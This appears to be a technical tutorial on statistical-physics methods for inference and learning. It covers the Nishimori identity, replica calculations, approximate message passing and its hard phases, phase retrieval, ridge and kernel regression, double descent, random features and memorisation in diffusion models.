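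The vectors $x^\mu$ have independent Gaussian components with variance 1, and $P_{\rm out}$ describes what the instrument does to $z^\mu$, including any noise. The load $\alpha = P/N$ is now the number of measurements per unknown. Different choices of output and prior give problems from different fields:

| Problem | Output $y$ | Signal |
|---|---|---|
| Perceptron with a teacher | sign of $z$ | the teacher's weights |
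| Multi-user radio | $z$ plus noise | one bit ($\pm1$) per user |
| Compressed sensing | $z$ | mostly zeros |
| Phase retrieval | $\lvert z\rvert$ | Gaussian |

### The signal as a posterior sample

One can generate such a problem in two equivalent orders. The natural order is to draw the signal from the prior and then the measurements from the signal. But Bayes' rule gives

$$P(w^*)\,P(y\mid w^*) = P(y)\,P(w^*\mid y),$$

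so drawing the measurements first and then the signal from the posterior produces exactly the same pairs. For anyone who has seen only $y$, the true signal is therefore one more sample from the posterior. If $w^1$ and $w^2$ are two independent posterior samples, then for any function $f$

$$\mathbb{E}\,f(w^*, w^1) = \mathbb{E}\,f(w^2, w^1).$$

This is the Nishimori identity. Hidetoshi Nishimori found it around 1980 in spin glasses with a special symmetry, but Zdeborová and Krzakala (2015), in *Statistical physics of inference*, stress that it requires only that the prior and noise model be correct, not that symmetry. *Information-theoretic reduction of deep neural networks to linear models* (2025) states the identity for any number of samples and, taking $f$ to be the normalised inner product, shows that the teacher-student overlap $R$ and the student-student overlap $q$ have the same average.

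A one-bit example shows what happens when the student's model is wrong. Let the signal be $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and let the measurement be correct 90% of the time. A posterior sample agrees with the measurement with probability 0.9, so it agrees with the signal with probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. Two posterior samples also agree with each other with probability 0.82. A student who wrongly believes that the measurement is 99% reliable draws samples that agree with each other 98% of the time but with the signal only 89% of the time.

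This mismatch is a useful warning sign. *Bayes-optimal inference for spreading processes on random networks* (2023) compares averages over an algorithm's estimated posterior with the same quantities evaluated at the true signal. If they differ, the algorithm has not reached the Bayes-optimal answer.

The identity also leads to replica symmetry. If we add a small term $h\, w\cdot w^*$ to the exponent of the posterior, the first derivative of the free entropy with respect to $h$ is the average of $R$, and the second derivative is $N$ times the variance of $R$. Wherever the free entropy is smooth, this variance vanishes as $1/N$, so $R$ takes a single value. Since the identity holds for every function of the overlap, $q$ has the same distribution as $R$ and also takes a single value, so replica symmetry holds. A rigorous proof needs more care, but *Overlap matrix concentration in optimal Bayesian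 inference* (2019) describes such proofs as standard when the overlap is a scalar and the model is modified slightly in a suitable way.

Zdeborová and Krzakala use a card game to show how the wrong temperature can mislead the student. Each of $N$ people holds a card marked $+1$ or $-1$. An interviewer asks randomly chosen pairs whether their cards match, and each answer is correct with probability $p$. The posterior over the cards is the Gibbs distribution of a spin glass, with the answers as couplings and inverse temperature $\frac12\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. The student can infer the cards better than chance only if the average person takes part in more than $1/(2p-1)^2$ questions, which is 4 for $p = 0.75$. At the correct temperature, the overlap always has a single value. A student who looks for the single most probable set of cards is using zero temperature instead. With too few questions,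 the system at zero temperature is in a spin-glass phase, and the student gets a definite answer unrelated to the cards.

### The formula for the smallest error

With every overlap equal to $q$, the calculation for $n$ students and one signal goes through as it did for the perceptron. Barbier and colleagues write the result as

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\log Z \;\to\; \max_{q}\,\min_{r}\Big\{\psi(r) + \alpha\,\Psi(q) - \frac{rq}{2}\Big\},$$

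$$\psi(r) = \mathbb{E}\log\int dP_0(w)\, e^{\,r w w_0 + \sqrt r\, w\zeta - r w^2/2}, \qquad \Psi(q) = \mathbb{E}\log \mathbb{E}_s\, P_{\rm out}\big(y \mid \sqrt q\, v + \sqrt{\rho-q}\, s\big).$$

Here $w_0$ is a draw from the prior, and $\zeta$, $v$ and $s$ are Gaussian variables with variance 1. Both functions describe problems with one unknown. In $\psi$, a student estimates one component of the signal from $\sqrt r\,w_0 + \zeta$, so $r$ is a signal-to-noise ratio. In $\Psi$, a student predicts one output, knowing the part $\sqrt q\, v$ of $z$ but not the rest. The formula couples the two problems because better estimates of the components make the outputs more predictable, and the outputs determine how precise the estimates are.

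The extra variable $r$ comes from the Fourier integral, and minimising over it leaves a function of $q$ alone. For a Gaussian signal with $\rho = 1$, this minimisation turns the terms containing $r$ into $\frac12[\log(1-q)+q]$, the entropic term of the teacher-student perceptron. The correct $q$ is a maximum of the resulting function, unlike in the storage problem. The signal and the $n$ students have $n(n+1)/2$ overlaps among them, and this number stays positive as $n$ shrinks to zero, so maxima do not become minima.

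The smallest possible mean squared error follows in one line. The estimator that achieves it is the posterior mean $\langle w\rangle$, and

$$\frac1N\,\mathbb{E}\,|w^* - \langle w\rangle|^2 = \rho - 2q + q = \rho - q,$$

because $w^*\cdot\langle w\rangle/N$ is the overlap between signal and student, $|\langle w\rangle|^2/N$ is the overlap between two students, and both equal $q$. In the one-bit example, $q = 0.82 - 0.18 = 0.64$, so the error is 0.36.

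The free entropy also gives the mutual information, the amount by which the measurements reduce the uncertainty about the signal. Here $Z$ is the probability of the observed outputs, so $-\mathbb{E}\log Z$ is their entropy. Subtracting the entropy due to the noise gives the mutual information. For a perceptron with noiseless labels, the noise term is zero, and the first labels each provide $\log 2$, or one bit, of information.

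### Codes, radio and sparse signals

Physicists first applied these ideas to communications. In 1989 Nicolas Sourlas pointed out that an error-correcting code can be treated as a spin glass. The bits of the message are the spins, the transmitted symbols are products of several bits, and the received symbols are the couplings, some with the wrong sign because of noise. Decoding at the temperature that matches the noise gives the fewest wrong bits.

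In 2002 Toshiyuki Tanaka used replicas to analyse a radio system in which many users transmit at the same time. Each user multiplies a bit by a personal random sequence, and the receiver records only the sum, plus noise of variance $\sigma^2$. In this problem the two stationarity conditions become

$$r = \frac{\alpha}{\sigma^2 + 1 - q}, \qquad q = \mathbb{E}_\zeta\tanh\big(r + \sqrt r\,\zeta\big).$$

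Each user's bit effectively arrives alone, with noise $\sigma^2$ from the channel plus noise $1-q$ from the other users whose bits are still uncertain. The receiver gets a fraction $H(\sqrt r)$ of the bits wrong.

Compressed sensing asks for a sparse signal, such as an image with few non-zero coefficients, from fewer measurements than unknowns. Let a fraction $\rho$ of the components be non-zero. The common recovery method chooses, among all signals that fit the measurements, the one with the smallest sum of absolute values $\sum_i |w_i|$. This is a zero-temperature problem with a mismatched prior, so the Nishimori identity does not apply, but the problem is convex. Kabashima, Wadayama and Tanaka (2009), in *A typical reconstruction limit of compressed sensing based on Lp-norm minimization*, found with replicas that the method succeeds above a load that one can write as

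$$\alpha_c = \rho + 2(1-\rho)H(t), \qquad \text{where}\quad \rho\, t = 2(1-\rho)\big[G(t) - tH(t)\big].$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ this gives 0.83129. Solving a million random problems at each of several sizes, from 10 to 30 unknowns, and extrapolating to infinite size gave 0.83165. At a load of 0.5, up to 19% of the signal's components can be non-zero, or one for every 2.6 measurements. The worst-case guarantee used for comparison needs at least 56 measurements per non-zero component, though it covers every sparse signal and allows no error. A follow-up paper, *Statistical Mechanical Analysis of a Typical Reconstruction Limit of Compressed Sensing* (2010), found the same threshold for all rotationally invariant measurement matrices.

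Looking instead for the signal with the fewest non-zero components gives the lowest possible threshold, $\alpha = \rho$, or one measurement per non-zero component. Kabashima and colleagues could not trust this value because the replica-symmetric solution failed the de Almeida–Thouless test. The Bayes-optimal calculation gives the same threshold, and replica symmetry holds in that case. But both methods would take exponentially long if carried out directly.

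### Approximate message passing

AMP is a fast way to approximate the posterior mean. It is simplest for linear measurements with Gaussian noise, $y = Aw^* + \text{noise}$, where the rows of $A$ are $x^\mu/\sqrt N$. From a current estimate $\hat w^t$, each step computes

$$u^t = y - A\hat w^t + \frac{c_t}{\alpha}\,u^{t-1}, \qquad \hat w^{t+1} = \eta_t\Big(\hat w^t + \frac1\alpha A^{\mathsf T}u^t\Big).$$

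The vector $u^t$ is the part of the measurements that the current estimate does not explain, plus a correction. Multiplying $u^t$ by $A^{\mathsf T}$ gives a suggested change to each component of the estimate. The function $\eta_t$ then replaces each updated component with the posterior mean of the true component, given that the updated value is a draw from the prior plus Gaussian noise. For radio bits, this mean is $\tanh(r_t h)$, where $h$ is the noisy value.

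The correction, called the Onsager term, contains $c_t$, the average slope of the previous $\eta$. The algorithm uses the same matrix $A$ at every step, so after one step the estimate depends on $A$ and, without the correction, its errors would no longer look like fresh noise. Loureiro explains that the Onsager term removes this dependence. Thouless, Anderson and Palmer's equations for the SK model already contained such a term, but for years physicists found that iterating them often failed to converge, even where replica symmetry held. Erwin Bolthausen showed that the correction had to use a value from an earlier step. The name AMP comes from 2009 work on compressed sensing by David Donoho, Arian Maleki and Andrea Montanari.

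With the correction in place, the input to $\eta_t$ is the true signal plus Gaussian noise, and two numbers describe the whole algorithm. Each entry of $u^t$ has variance $\sigma^2 + \rho - q_t$, from the measurement noise and the remaining error, where $q_t$ is the overlap between the estimate and the signal. Combining all the measurements divides this variance by $\alpha$. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore $r_t = \alpha/(\sigma^2+\rho-q_t)$, the expression that appeared in the radio problem. For general outputs, a version called generalised AMP first estimates each $z^\mu$ from $y^\mu$, and the tracking equations, known as state evolution, are

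$$r_t = 2\alpha\,\Psi'(q_t), \qquad q_{t+1} = 2\psi'(r_t).$$

Setting the derivatives of the replica formula to zero gives $r = 2\alpha\Psi'(q)$ and $q = 2\psi'(r)$. These are the tracking equations for AMP without the time index, so AMP can only converge to a stationary point of the replica formula. Mathematicians have proved the tracking equations without using replicas.

### When the algorithm stops too early

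If the replica formula has one maximum as a function of $q$, AMP converges to it and reaches the Bayes-optimal error, which is the smallest possible. If it has two, the higher one gives the Bayes-optimal error. But AMP normally starts at $q=0$, with no knowledge of the signal, and stops at the first maximum it reaches, which may be the lower one.

In the radio problem, suppose that $\sigma^2 = 0.05$ and the sequences are so short that there are only 0.55 measurements per user. The equations have one solution at $r\approx1.42$ with 12% wrong bits and another at $r\approx10.6$ with 0.06%. Comparing the free entropies shows that the second is optimal. AMP gets 23% of the bits wrong after one step and 19% after two, and stops improving at 12%.

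The hard phase is the range of loads in which this happens. It begins where the better maximum becomes the higher one and ends where the worse maximum disappears. In this example, it runs from about 0.50 to 0.56 measurements per user. Below the hard phase, even the optimal receiver makes many errors, and above it, AMP is optimal.

The perceptron with weights $\pm1$ has a wider hard phase. The examples determine the teacher once the load reaches 1.245, but Barbier and colleagues calculate that AMP finds it only above 1.493. With 10,000 weights, the difference is about 2,500 examples. Physicists had found 1.493 long before as the load where a solution of the replica equations disappears, but had not connected it to any algorithm. With continuous weights on the sphere, there is only one maximum, and AMP reaches the Bayes-optimal error at every load.

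Barbier and colleagues also study a rule whose output is the sign of $|z| - K$, with $K\approx0.67$ chosen so that both labels are equally common. The teacher's $N$ binary weights contain $N$ bits and each label provides at most one bit, so no student can succeed below a load of 1. The optimal student succeeds at exactly 1, whereas AMP needs a load of 1.566. An ordinary network with two hidden layers learned the rule only approximately, even with far more examples.

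Water below its freezing point can also stay liquid, although ice is more stable, until a small crystal forms by chance and grows. Zdeborová and Krzakala point out that this cannot happen when every variable interacts with every other, because there is no small region that could freeze first. Engineers can create such a region only if they design the measurements. In a method called spatial coupling, they divide the unknowns into a chain of blocks, measure neighbouring blocks together and give the first block extra measurements. Once the algorithm has recovered the first block, it can recover the next, and so on along the chain. This method can remove the hard phase in error-correcting codes and compressed sensing.

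### Measurements without signs

In X-ray crystallography and some kinds of optics, detectors record a wave's strength but not its phase. The real-valued version of this problem is to recover $w^*$ from $y^\mu = |z^\mu|$. The signals $w^*$ and $-w^*$ give identical data, so the aim is to recover the signal up to an overall sign.

Let the signal be Gaussian with $\rho = 1$ and the measurements noiseless. If AMP already knows the part $\omega = \sqrt q\, v$ of $z$, the two candidates for $z$ are $y$ and $-y$, and its best estimate is $y\tanh\big(y\omega/(1-q)\big)$. The tracking equations become

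$$r_t = \frac{\alpha}{(1-q_t)^2}\left\{\mathbb{E}\left[z^2\tanh^2\!\Big(\frac{z\,\omega}{1-q_t}\Big)\right] - q_t\right\}, \qquad q_{t+1} = \frac{r_t}{1+r_t}.$$

At $q=0$ both signs are equally likely, so the estimate is zero and AMP does not move. A random start in a finite system has a small overlap with the signal, of order $1/\sqrt N$, so what matters is whether a small overlap grows. For small $q$ the equations reduce to $q_{t+1}\approx 2\alpha q_t$. AMP therefore learns nothing below a load of $1/2$, and above it the overlap grows until it reaches a fixed point. Solving the equations numerically gives these fixed points:

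| Load $\alpha$ | Overlap reached by AMP | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.78 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 1.01 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.10 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 1.125 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The fixed point disappears at a load of about 1.128, where the error is still about 0.15. Above that, AMP recovers the signal perfectly.

The optimal student needs a load of only 1 to recover the signal perfectly. Near $q = 1$, the replica formula behaves like $\frac{\alpha-1}{2}\log\frac{1}{1-q}$, which goes to minus infinity if $\alpha < 1$ and to plus infinity if $\alpha > 1$, so perfect recovery becomes the highest maximum as soon as the load exceeds 1. Counting equations gives the same threshold. With more measurements than unknowns, a wrong choice of signs almost surely gives linear equations with no solution, so one could in principle try all $2^P$ choices until the equations are consistent. With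 1,000 unknowns, the hard phase runs from about 1,000 to 1,128 measurements.

The gap between the optimal student and AMP can be much wider. According to Barbier and colleagues, if only 5% of the components are non-zero, the optimal student needs 0.05 measurements per unknown, whether or not the measurements include their signs. Without the signs, AMP learns nothing below 0.5 measurements per unknown, ten times as many.

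The measurement matrix matters too. Maillard, Loureiro and colleagues (2020), in *Phase retrieval in high dimensions*, calculated the thresholds for several kinds:

| Signal and matrix | AMP beats guessing | Perfect recovery possible | AMP recovers perfectly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real, Gaussian | 0.5 | 1 | 1.13 |
| Real, orthogonal columns | 1.5 | 1 | 1.58 |
| Complex, Gaussian | 1 | 2 | 2.03 |
| Complex, unitary columns | 2 | 2 | 2.27 |

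When the measurement matrix is real with orthogonal columns and the load is between 1 and 1.5, the data determine the signal completely, but AMP does no better than guessing. Maillard and colleagues derived the general formula with replicas. They proved it for Gaussian matrices and, if the signal is Gaussian, for products of a Gaussian matrix with another matrix. They left it as a conjecture for other rotationally invariant matrices, including those with orthogonal columns.

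### Hard for AMP or hard for everyone

AMP's tracking equations imply that it fails in the hard phase of these models. Researchers only conjecture that every other fast algorithm fails there too. Barbier and colleagues wrote in 2017 that they knew of no efficient algorithm that did better than AMP in this phase, and tended to believe that none existed.

Several results support them. Loureiro cites a proof that AMP is optimal among first-order methods, which only multiply by the data matrix and apply functions to individual entries. These include many gradient methods. In a large class of models that includes phase retrieval, the load at which AMP starts to beat guessing also matches the limit for algorithms that compute low-degree polynomials of the data. Monte Carlo sampling tends to get stuck as AMP does, since it also explores the worse maximum first.

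But the conjecture is false as a statement about all algorithms. Zdeborová and Krzakala gave a counterexample in 2015. Suppose each measurement reveals the product of three unknown $\pm1$ variables. Message-passing algorithms recover no information about the variables from any number of such measurements proportional to $N$. Yet if we write $+1$ as 0 and $-1$ as 1, the products become sums modulo 2, and Gaussian elimination easily solves the linear equations.

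Noiseless phase retrieval turned out to be another exception. Take $N+1$ measurements. Since the vectors $x^\mu$ have only $N$ components, there are coefficients $c_\mu$ with $\sum_\mu c_\mu x^\mu = 0$, and therefore $\sum_\mu c_\mu z^\mu = 0$. Writing $z^\mu = s_\mu y^\mu$ with unknown signs $s_\mu$ gives

$$\sum_{\mu=1}^{N+1} s_\mu\,\big(c_\mu y^\mu\big) = 0.$$

The numbers in brackets are known, so the task is to choose signs that make them add up to zero. This resembles the subset-sum problem, which is hard in the worst case. But for random numbers known to enough digits, the Lenstra–Lenstra–Lovász (LLL) algorithm, which searches for short integer vectors in a lattice, can solve it in polynomial time. *Lattice-Based Methods Surpass Sum-of-Squares in Clustering* (2021) describes how this approach solved noiseless phase retrieval throughout its hard phase, and also uses LLL to solve a clustering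 problem. According to Loureiro, the running time grows as $N^6$. For 1,000 unknowns, that is roughly $10^{18}$ operations, compared with a few million for one step of AMP.

Both exceptions rely on exact algebraic relations, which even a little noise destroys. It remains a plausible conjecture that no noise-tolerant polynomial-time algorithm can beat AMP in the hard phase. Loureiro describes AMP as the best known algorithm of this kind for most random estimation problems, but nobody has proved that a better one cannot exist.

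## Regression, kernels and random features

When the loss is the squared error and the student is linear in its weights, every integral in the replica calculation is Gaussian. There is also no hard phase, because training only requires solving linear equations. One can also derive the answer from random matrix theory, the study of the eigenvalues of large random matrices, so this is a good case for checking the replica method.

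### The ridge regression error

Let the labels come from a linear teacher with noise of variance $\sigma^2$,

$$y^\mu = \frac{w^*\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt N} + \text{noise},$$

with Gaussian inputs and $|w^*|^2 = N$, so that the signal has variance 1. Ridge regression minimises

$$\frac12\sum_{\mu=1}^P\Big(y^\mu - \frac{w\cdot x^\mu}{\sqrt N}\Big)^2 + \frac\lambda2|w|^2.$$

The excess error $\mathcal E = |w-w^*|^2/N$ is the mean squared difference between student and teacher on a new input, without the label noise.

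The tutorial by Bordelon and colleagues works through the replica calculation. On a training example, replica $a$ misses the label by $e_a = (w^a - w^*)\cdot x/\sqrt N - \text{noise}$. These misses are jointly Gaussian with covariance $Q_{ab}+\sigma^2$, where $Q_{ab} = (w^a-w^*)\cdot(w^b-w^*)/N$. The average over one example is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\,e^{-\frac\beta2\sum_a e_a^2} = \det\big[I+\beta(Q+\sigma^2J)\big]^{-1/2},$$

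where every entry of the matrix $J$ is 1. For the perceptron, the same step left an average of $\log H$ that one has to evaluate numerically.

The loss is convex with a single minimum, so replica symmetry is safe. As the temperature falls, all the replicas settle into that minimum. We can then write $Q_{ab}=\mathcal E$ for different replicas and $Q_{aa} = \mathcal E+\chi/\beta$, where $\chi$ measures how far a weight still fluctuates. For small $n$,

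$$\frac1n\log\det\big[I+\beta(Q+\sigma^2J)\big] \to \log(1+\chi)+\frac{\beta(\mathcal E+\sigma^2)}{1+\chi}.$$

The last term pulls on each weight like a spring of stiffness $\alpha/(1+\chi)$, and the penalty adds a stiffness of $\lambda$. At inverse temperature $\beta$, a spring of stiffness $s$ fluctuates with variance $1/(\beta s)$, so

$$\chi = \frac{1}{\lambda+\alpha/(1+\chi)}.$$

Random matrix theory gives the same equation. If the rows of $X$ are $x^\mu/\sqrt N$, then $\chi$ is the average of $1/(\text{eigenvalue}+\lambda)$ over the eigenvalues of $X^{\mathsf T}X$. Marchenko and Pastur found the distribution of these eigenvalues in 1967.

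It is convenient to replace $\chi$ by the effective regularisation $\kappa = \lambda(1+\chi)$, which solves

$$\kappa = \lambda+\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\alpha}.$$

Averaged over training sets, the student's weights are $w^*$ multiplied by $\alpha/(\alpha+\kappa)$. If $X^{\mathsf T}X$ were exactly $\alpha$ times the identity, the factor would be $\alpha/(\alpha+\lambda)$. So the randomness of a finite training set acts like an additional penalty, which Loureiro calls self-induced regularisation. If there are fewer examples than weights, this effect remains even without an explicit penalty, because $\kappa$ tends to $1-\alpha$ as $\lambda\to0$. Otherwise $\kappa$ tends to 0.

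The remaining saddle-point equation gives the error:

$$\mathcal E = \Big(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+\alpha}\Big)^2+\gamma\,(\mathcal E+\sigma^2),\qquad \gamma=\frac{\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2}.$$

The first term comes from shrinking the weights. The second is the noise that gets into them. The student's own error $\mathcal E$ appears next to $\sigma^2$ because any part of a label that the student cannot predict has the same effect as noise. Solving for $\mathcal E$,

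$$\mathcal E = \frac{\kappa^2+\sigma^2\alpha}{(\kappa+\alpha)^2-\alpha}.$$

### Double descent

Without a penalty, the limit $\lambda\to0$ selects the least-squares solution, or the one with the smallest norm if many weight vectors fit the data exactly. Let $g = N/P = 1/\alpha$ be the number of parameters per example. Then

$$\mathcal E = \begin{cases}\dfrac{\sigma^2 g}{1-g} & g<1,\\[2mm] \Big(1-\dfrac1g\Big)+\dfrac{\sigma^2}{g-1} & g>1.\end{cases}$$

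With a noise variance of 0.1, this gives:

| Parameters per example $g$ | Excess error, minimum norm | Excess error, best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| 1.1 | 1.09 | 0.31 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.57 |

A student that always answered zero would have an error of 1, so at $g=1.1$ the trained student does worse than one that learned nothing. The error diverges at $g=1$ and falls again on the other side, a pattern known as double descent.

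In the formula, the peak occurs because $\gamma$ reaches 1. Without a penalty, $\gamma$ equals $g$ below the peak and $1/g$ above it, and as it approaches 1, almost all of the student's error feeds back into its weights. The peak can also be explained by the smallest eigenvalue of $X^{\mathsf T}X$, which is about $(\sqrt\alpha-1)^2$, or 0.17 at $g=0.5$ but only 0.003 at $g=0.9$. When this eigenvalue is small, the inputs hardly vary along its eigenvector, so the student needs a very large weight in that direction to fit a little noise. Once there are many more weights than examples, many exact fits exist, and the one with the smallest norm no longer needs such extreme weights.

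For $g<1$, the replica result can be checked against an exact one at finite size. With Gaussian inputs, the expected least-squares error is $\sigma^2N/(P-N-1)$, by a standard result about inverse random matrices. For 100 weights and 200 examples this is 0.101, compared with the replica value of 0.100.

Double descent became widely known, and got its name, through a 2019 paper by Mikhail Belkin and colleagues. Physicists had derived the curve long before. Loureiro traces the exact error to work by John Hertz and Anders Krogh in 1991 and 1992, and *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (2025) dates it about three decades back, at least to Manfred Opper.

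Above the peak, the error falls to 0.53 at $g\approx1.46$ but then climbs back towards 1, so this model does not show that bigger students are better. The teacher has as many weights as the student, so each parameter added to the student also adds a teacher weight to learn. A larger student would help only if its extra parameters improved the fit to a fixed target.

A large enough penalty removes the peak. With too small a penalty, the error peaks near $\alpha = 1+\lambda$, and more data can make the student worse. Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectral Bias and Task-Model Alignment Explain Generalization in Kernel Regression*, found that the best choice is $\lambda=\sigma^2$ at every load. This makes sense because ridge regression with that penalty computes the posterior mean for a Gaussian teacher, which is Bayes-optimal. The excess error then simplifies to $\kappa-\lambda$,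 shown in the last column of the table. Simulations with 800 weights agreed with these curves.

Stopping training early has a similar effect to adding a penalty. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that this may be why scaling studies of language models and vision transformers generally show no double descent.

### Kernels

Kernel regression extends the same calculation to nonlinear functions. A kernel $K(x,x')$ measures the similarity of two inputs, for example by a Gaussian function of their distance, and the student's prediction is a weighted sum of the similarities between the new input and the training inputs. To turn this into linear regression, one needs the kernel's eigenfunctions $\phi_\rho$ and eigenvalues $\eta_\rho$. For inputs with density $p(x)$, these satisfy

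$$\int dx'\,p(x')\,K(x,x')\,\phi_\rho(x') = \eta_\rho\,\phi_\rho(x).$$

Write the target as $\sum_\rho \bar w_\rho\sqrt{\eta_\rho}\,\phi_\rho(x)$. The student then has one weight for each eigenfunction, usually infinitely many in all, and a larger eigenvalue means a larger input. Bordelon, Canatar and Pehlevan (2020), in *Spectrum Dependent Learning Curves in Kernel Regression and Wide Neural Networks*, calculated the error for labels without noise, and Canatar and colleagues added the noise:

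$$\mathcal E = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\left[\sum_\rho \eta_\rho\bar w_\rho^2\Big(\frac{\kappa}{\kappa+P\eta_\rho}\Big)^2+\gamma\sigma^2\right],$$

$$\kappa = \lambda+\sum_\rho\frac{\kappa\,\eta_\rho}{\kappa+P\eta_\rho},\qquad \gamma=\sum_\rho\frac{P\eta_\rho^2}{(\kappa+P\eta_\rho)^2}.$$

- $\eta_\rho\bar w_\rho^2$ is the target's power in eigenfunction $\rho$, its contribution to the mean square of the target.
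- $\kappa/(\kappa+P\eta_\rho)$ is the fraction of that component that the average student has not yet learned.
- $\kappa$ is again the effective regularisation, and $\lambda$ the explicit penalty.
- $\gamma$ is the share of the noise, including the student's own error, that returns as error.

If $N$ eigenvalues equal $1/N$ and the rest are zero, these are the ridge formulas again.

In their 2020 kernel paper, Bordelon and colleagues derive the noiseless formula in two ways. The first adds examples one at a time and averages the numerator and denominator of the resulting change separately. The second uses replicas, with a saddle-point approximation at finite size. Neither derivation is rigorous, but they reach the same result through different approximations.

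The formula predicts the order of learning. The student has largely learned a component once $P\eta_\rho$ exceeds $\kappa$, so components with large eigenvalues come first. Without a penalty, dividing the equation for $\kappa$ by $\kappa$ and multiplying by $P$ gives

$$\sum_\rho\frac{P\eta_\rho}{\kappa+P\eta_\rho} = P.$$

The learned fractions add up to the number of examples. Whether a kernel suits a task therefore depends on which of its eigenfunctions carry the target's power. Canatar and colleagues showed that, with the same kernel and inputs and no noise, a target with more of its power in the leading eigenfunctions has a lower relative error at every training-set size.

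Power-law learning curves also follow. Suppose that the eigenvalues fall as $\rho^{-b}$ and the target's power as $\rho^{-a}$, and that the labels have no noise. Without a penalty, the student learns roughly the first $P$ components. The power in the rest is about $P^{-(a-1)}$. The first few components also keep a small error, which falls as $P^{-2b}$, and the slower of the two decides the rate:

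$$\mathcal E\sim P^{-\min(a-1,\,2b)}.$$

With a fixed penalty, the student learns only the components for which $P\eta_\rho$ exceeds $\lambda$. There are about $P^{1/b}$ of these, so the exponent is divided by $b$. For $a=2$ and $b=1.5$, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10 without a penalty and by a factor of about 4.6 with one.

For some inputs the components come in large groups with equal eigenvalues. If the inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in $D$ dimensions and the kernel depends only on the angle between them, the eigenfunctions are polynomials, and there are about $D^k/k!$ of degree $k$. With $D=100$, the student needs on the order of 100 examples to learn the linear part of the target, 5,000 for the quadratic part and 170,000 for the cubic part. Learning each part repeats the ridge problem, with the parts of higher degree acting as label noise and their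 eigenvalues adding to the penalty. Since the error can peak once for each part, it may rise and fall several times as the training set grows.

These results also apply to some neural networks. If a network is extremely wide and starts from suitable random weights, gradient descent changes each weight so little that the network's output is almost linear in the changes. Training it to zero squared loss is then equivalent to kernel regression with the neural tangent kernel and no penalty. Bordelon and colleagues tested this on inputs from a sphere, using a two-layer network with 10,000 hidden units and a four-layer network with 500 units per layer, and the measured errors followed the theory closely. Canatar and colleagues found that the errors depart from the theory for large training sets, even with 50,000 hidden units, because the network's finite width then affects the error.

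### A frozen first layer

The random features model keeps the width finite. It is a two-layer network whose first layer is random and stays fixed, so training only adjusts the $N$ output weights $a_i$:

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^N a_i\,h\Big(\frac{\theta_i\cdot x}{\sqrt D}\Big).$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the random weight vector of hidden unit $i$ and $h$ is the activation function. The number of parameters $N$ can now differ from the number of inputs $D$, so overfitting could peak either when the number of examples $P$ equals $D$, as in linear regression, or when $P$ equals $N$.

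d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the two kinds of overfitting*, found that both peaks can occur in the same learning curve. They used a replica formula for the test error, which Song Mei and Andrea Montanari had earlier derived rigorously. With 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden units and very noisy labels, a network with a tanh activation has one peak near 100 examples and another near 1,000.

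We can see why by splitting each hidden unit's output into a part that is linear in $x$ and a remainder. In the limit of large $N$, $P$ and $D$, the remainder behaves like independent Gaussian noise. The linear parts of all the units together span only $D$ directions, so the student can overfit them when $P\approx D$. The remainders span as many directions as there are units, which leads to the second peak at $P\approx N$, where the network can just fit every label.

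The two peaks respond differently to changes in the model. At $P\approx D$ the remainder acts as a built-in ridge penalty on the linear part, which keeps the first peak finite. This peak comes only from label noise and shrinks as the activation becomes more nonlinear. It is clear with tanh, where the linear part accounts for about 92% of the mean square output, and much weaker with a ReLU, where the linear part accounts for half. Adding a further ridge penalty hardly changes the peak.

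The second peak appears even without label noise, because the fit also depends on the random first layer. Adding an explicit penalty or averaging the predictions of several networks with different first layers reduces the peak.

d'Ascoli and colleagues saw the same two peaks in ordinary networks with three trained layers. The first peak formed early in training and the second much later. This fits the explanation, since gradient descent needs a time proportional to 1/eigenvalue to learn a direction, and very small eigenvalues cause the second peak.

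A frozen first layer also limits what the network can learn. Loureiro's counting argument for ridge regression is that the trained network can combine only as many independent functions as it has hidden units or training examples, whichever is smaller, but there are on the order of $D^k$ independent polynomials of degree $k$. If $N$ and $P$ are both proportional to $D$, the network can learn only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as label noise. With 1,000 inputs there are about 500,000 quadratic terms, so learning a general quadratic target takes at least that many hidden units and that many examples. Even the simple target $x_1x_2$ can't be learned when $N$ and $P$ are proportional to $D$, because a random first layer doesn't favor the two inputs that matter. Training the first layer can remove this limit.

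### Overfitting in diffusion models

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise step by step. To train one, engineers add noise to real images and have a network predict the noise from the result. This is regression with a squared loss, and in other problems of this kind very large networks can do well even when they fit the training data exactly. In diffusion models, they start to reproduce their training images. In September 2026, Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues explained the difference with a random features model in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*.

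Training uses $P$ images, each with $m$ different draws of the noise. Ordinary regression corresponds to $m=1$. In practice each pass through the data uses new noise, so $m$ is the number of passes, which is about 2,000 for some well-known image models.

Urfin and colleagues use replicas to calculate two averages over the inverse of a large random matrix that contains the correlations between hidden units. These averages determine the training loss, the test loss, and the test loss's bias and variance. The partition function is a Gaussian integral, and different replicas have zero overlap, so the annealed average would give the same answer. They state the result as a theorem, although the derivation relies on the replica method and on replacing the hidden units' outputs with Gaussian variables. Simulations of the random features model agree with the result.

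With little or no penalty, the test loss goes through three stages as the number of hidden units $N$ grows:

- Up to $N\approx P$ it falls.
- Between $N\approx P$ and $N= Pm$ it rises to a peak, at the point where the network can fit every noisy example.
- Beyond the peak it falls again. For $m=1$ it ends up below its earlier minimum, but for larger $m$ it levels off above it.

The last stage differs from ordinary regression because a large network memorises the training set. With many noise draws per image, the function that best fits the training data pulls any noisy image back to one of the training images, and a large network comes close to this function. The variance still falls after the peak, as in regression, but the bias starts to grow at $N\approx P$ and stays high. When $m$ is in the thousands, the peak lies at very large network sizes, so practical models are on the rising part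 of the curve before it.

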